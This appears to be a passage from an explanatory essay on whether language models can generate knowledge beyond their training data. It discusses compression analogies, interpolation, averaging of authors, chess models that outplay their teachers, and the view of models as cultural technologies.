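Filling a gap is already an ampliative step, because what surrounds the gap doesn't guarantee what was in it. The picture does conflict with the middle claim, because a restored image can at best match the original. On this picture, anything a model adds to its corpus should be an error.

Chiang also supplies the best objection. The best way to compress a file of a million worked examples of arithmetic would be to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could also do every sum not in the file. Chiang thought that language models had not discovered these rules, because GPT-3 was right only 10 percent of the time on five-digit numbers and did not seem to carry the 1. That was reasonable evidence about GPT-3, but the network trained on addition modulo 113 did very nearly what the objection describes when it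 replaced its memorized sums with a general method.

Prediction and compression are in fact mathematically equivalent. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the model from the lawn example, which gives "wet" a probability of 0.7, "green" 0.2 and "dry" 0.1. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into three parts with those lengths and keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token. The sender then divides that part in the same way for the token after it, and so on to the end of the text. The length of the last part equals p, the probability that the model gave to the whole text. Any number inside that part lets the receiver, who runs the same model, recover every token. Writing down such a number takes about

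log₂(1/p) bits

Encoding "wet" therefore takes 0.51 bits, and encoding "dry" takes 3.32. The average over the ten lawn cases is 1.16 bits, which is the earlier table's loss of 0.80 in different units, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a standard image format, reduced the photographs to 58.5 percent, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3 percent. These figures exclude the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so this method would not save space on a small file. The results show that a model can pick up regularities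 in data quite unlike most of what it was trained on.

That ability has limits. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to more kinds of sound, using models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and FLAC compressed the audio more than the models did in nearly every case. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language models about fourfold. The larger model often compressed slightly less than the smaller one.

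*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a blog about computational complexity, offers a better analogy. A JPEG file tries to preserve one particular picture. A language model has no need to preserve any particular encyclopedia article, because many other articles would explain the topic as well. The post compares this to concentrated orange juice. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes the water, and generating text adds new randomness. In symbols,

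|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

Here x is the original text, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x exactly. The program p is now a short one that describes a set of m texts that includes x. For example, let x be 1,000 digits, each picked at random from 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The description "1,000 even digits" is short, but it takes another 2,322 bits to pick x out of the strings that fit. A lossy copy would reproduce x with only a few wrong digits. A generator that stores just the description produces a different string of even digits, which is as typical of the set as x.

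Going from x to the description is induction. x also belongs to the set of all 1,000-digit strings, and nothing in it guarantees that the next string from the same source will have only even digits. So a model that works like concentrate can be right about new cases, whereas a blurry copy can be right about them only by luck.

Chiang proposed giving up the JPEG analogy if models could produce text good enough to train new models. Models now do this where someone can check the text. Reinforcement learning and Deductive Closure Training both rely on a model's own output. The analogy still works well for arbitrary facts, since a model that makes up a stranger's birthday is doing much the same thing as the copier that printed 14.13.

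### A store of patterns that blends neighbors

Chiang also describes ChatGPT as interpolating. When asked to write about losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it produces text that lies between the two. François Chollet, who defines interpolation as prediction along a manifold, has a more powerful version of this picture. He compares a language model to a database of small programs, which a prompt looks up and applies. "In the style of the Declaration" would be one such program and the lost sock its input. Because the programs are stored as points in a continuous space, the model can also use points between them.

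This version allows for many correct new answers, so it is compatible with much of the middle claim. It predicts that a model will do worse as a task gets further from familiar patterns. Several results fit this, including GPT-4's lower scores for arithmetic in less familiar bases.

*Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, a popular essay, makes a similar argument using Ord's idea of hyperpolation. It accepts that models can generate new knowledge, but holds that they do so mostly by applying existing tricks in new areas and are poor at finding new directions. When asked for ten original jokes, the leading models produced lines such as one about a phone whose night mode dims the screen and judges its owner. The essay finds models superb at parody, where the corpus already contains the pattern to follow. Its claim that AI alone has made no scientific discoveries is out of date, as is Ord's similar evidence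 from 2024. The jokes are a small and subjective sample, but the distinction between reusing a trick and inventing one is reasonable.

The blending picture doesn't explain how a network learns which things are neighbors. The network that learned addition modulo 113 had to find an arrangement of the numbers in which nearby points had similar answers. Most of the ampliative inference took place in learning that arrangement, and "blending" describes only what happens afterward.

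The picture is most plausible as a rejection of what the strong claim says about new concepts. The drug proposals that AI systems made and laboratories confirmed were new uses for existing compounds, and none required a concept that biologists lacked.

### An average of its authors

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, argues that language models express the "center of gravity" of what people have written on a subject. McBride calls "mean" a loose metaphor and gives "high-frequency-biased text pattern redeployment machines" as a more exact name. If 90 percent of the corpus attributes *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10 percent to Marlowe, the model will almost always answer Shakespeare. If most people wrongly believe that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand, the model may repeat the mistake.

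When a language model averages its training text, it averages probabilities rather than the answers themselves. Suppose half the pages about a bridge say that it opened in 1931 and the other half say 1941. The average date is 1936, but a well-trained model would almost never give that answer. It would assign probabilities of about one half each to 1931 and 1941. Sampling from those probabilities is like picking a page at random and repeating its date, while always choosing the most probable token is like giving the date that appears on the most pages.

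McBride accepts that models are good at induction when a problem resembles their training data, but argues that they cannot make scientific or strategic breakthroughs. New ideas are rare in the corpus, according to McBride, so the model assigns them probabilities too low for them ever to appear. The paper came out in March 2026, eight months before Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is even harder to explain on this account, because a model that reproduced the consensus would have agreed with the experts who believed the conjecture.

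The argument wrongly assumes that rare ideas are improbable in every context. A model's probabilities depend on the text so far. Number fields hardly ever come up in ordinary English, but they are a likely topic after several paragraphs about algebraic numbers. A long chain of reasoning can therefore reach an idea that would have been very improbable at the start.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

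If a model were an average of its authors, it should never be better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess, where ratings measure skill. They used games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion between January and October 2023. They trained separate transformers with 50 million weights on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time, without being given board positions, the rules or any information about which moves were good.

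Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | Not above 1500 |

Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 percent against them. The first model was therefore far stronger than anyone whose games it had learned from.

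The improvement depended on the low temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model can't surpass its best teacher at a temperature of 1. With unlimited data, it learns the average of the players' move probabilities. If rᵢ is how well player i does on average and there are k players, then

model's result = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k ≤ the largest rᵢ

Lowering the temperature changes this by concentrating the probability on the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose 40 percent of players find the good move in some position. The other 60 percent might split evenly among six blunders or all make the same one. The table shows how often a model that has learned these frequencies would play the good move.

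| Temperature | Six different blunders | One shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The good move wins the vote when the errors vary, even though most players miss it, but the vote makes the model worse when everyone makes the same mistake. The variety can also come from one person. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass a single teacher who usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random.

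In the chess experiment, the vote made a large difference in a few positions and little in the rest. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of best moves from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably for much of a game and then lose it with one blunder.

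Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model didn't improve on its teachers because their errors were less varied. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions and found the least variety in the games that included players rated up to 1500. That supports their explanation, but three models are too few to rule out an obvious alternative. All three ended up near 1500, which may be as well as a network of that size can play from the text of the moves.

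### Is a majority vote ampliative?

Counting which move players chose most often in a recorded position is deduction. Concluding that the most popular move is the best one is ampliative, because the players may share a mistake. Someone who knew the rules of chess and had unlimited time could deduce the best move, but the models had only the games. After about the fifteenth move, nearly every position is new, so the model has no recorded moves to count and must estimate what players would have done, which is also ampliative.

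The result therefore supports the middle claim within chess, but not the strong one. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Part of the credit also belongs to the researchers, because a low temperature helps only if errors are scattered, and they supplied that assumption.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways a model can outdo its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. They first repeated the majority-vote test. With 100 experts who each had 20 percent of the facts right and made independent errors, a model got over 80 percent right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

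A vote fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can surpass both only if, averaged over the test questions,

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well each expert answers a question, and g is the share of the text about that question that the expert wrote. For example, a lawyer and a doctor satisfy the condition if each writes most of the text about their own field. In the experiment, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

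The third way is to combine facts from different experts when no single expert knew them all. One expert might know who a person's mother is, and another where the mother was born. A model with a billion weights answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, against 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60 percent. This is the only one of the three ways in which the answers follow deductively from the training text, though it looks the most impressive because no single expert could have given them. Trusting the majority vote is ampliative, even though the vote only repeats what some expert had already written. Abreu and colleagues leave out the discovery of entirely new skills, which would bear on the strong claim.

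Maia-2, a chess model from a different project, shows another problem with the idea of a single average. It predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) chose positions where it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts in the model's internal activity, such as a threat to a particular piece. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate whatever the setting, so the model still represented the threats when it played like a beginner. Retraining only its output layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

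Maia-2 had learned from players at all levels, so it did not surpass its teachers, and the researchers retrained it with its own best moves as the answers. But the experiment shows that one set of weights can imitate many different players and that the input determines which one it imitates. A language model's default answer is likewise a poor guide to the best answer it could give. The average picture describes those default answers fairly well, as when GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for the more famous Istanbul.

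### A cultural technology

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe language models as cultural technologies that help people pass on what others already know. They compared how well models and children design new tools and discover new causal structures, and concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to do what a child can do. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extended the idea and argued that thinking of large models as intelligent agents is a mistake. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi compare these models to libraries and languages, and also to markets and bureaucracies.

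Part of this is about agency, which is a separate matter. A regression line is not an agent, yet its predictions are ampliative.

The comparisons also have different implications. A library stores what people wrote, and its readers draw the conclusions. A market combines what different people know. Suppose coffee growers in one country know that frost has damaged their crop, and a café chain in another knows that it will soon open many new branches. The price of coffee rises to reflect both facts, although nobody knows both. If a language model resembles a market, it should be able to reach conclusions that none of the people who wrote its training data reached, as the models trained on fictional experts did. Only the comparison with libraries gives a reason to expect transmission without innovation.

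The study with children tested models from 2023 or earlier, and its subtitle refers to what models cannot do "(yet)". Since then, laboratories have confirmed hypotheses from AI systems that nobody appears to have proposed before, such as Robin's suggestion that the glaucoma drug ripasudil might treat another eye disease. Such hypotheses are hard to describe as transmission alone. The picture is right that models depend heavily on other people's work, both before and after they produce an answer. But this dependence doesn't show that they add nothing, since scientists also learn most of what they know from others.

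### A mind free of its data

The opposite picture is that training text works like schooling, and that once a model has learned to reason, it no longer matters which examples taught it. Few researchers would defend this view in its pure form, though it is tempting after a run of famous proofs. McBride lists several optimists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and OpenAI, who expect models to go far beyond current human knowledge, but that expectation doesn't require models to be independent of their training data.

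If language models are general reasoners, they should do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem. Tests from several years have found that they don't. GPT-4 did worse at arithmetic in unusual bases than in base 10, and models' accuracy on a puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters varied when only the numbers changed. Newer models may close these gaps, but reasoning alone still can't supply a missing fact about the world, because the data processing inequality applies to them too.

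Mathematics comes closest to fitting the picture, because someone who has the axioms needs no further evidence to prove a theorem. Even there, Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis partly by imitating an older proof.

People depend on their data too. Evolution shaped the human brain in a world where nobody needed atomic physics, and physicists learned the subject from teachers and experiments. A learner can come to understand things far removed from the conditions that formed it while still depending on those conditions.
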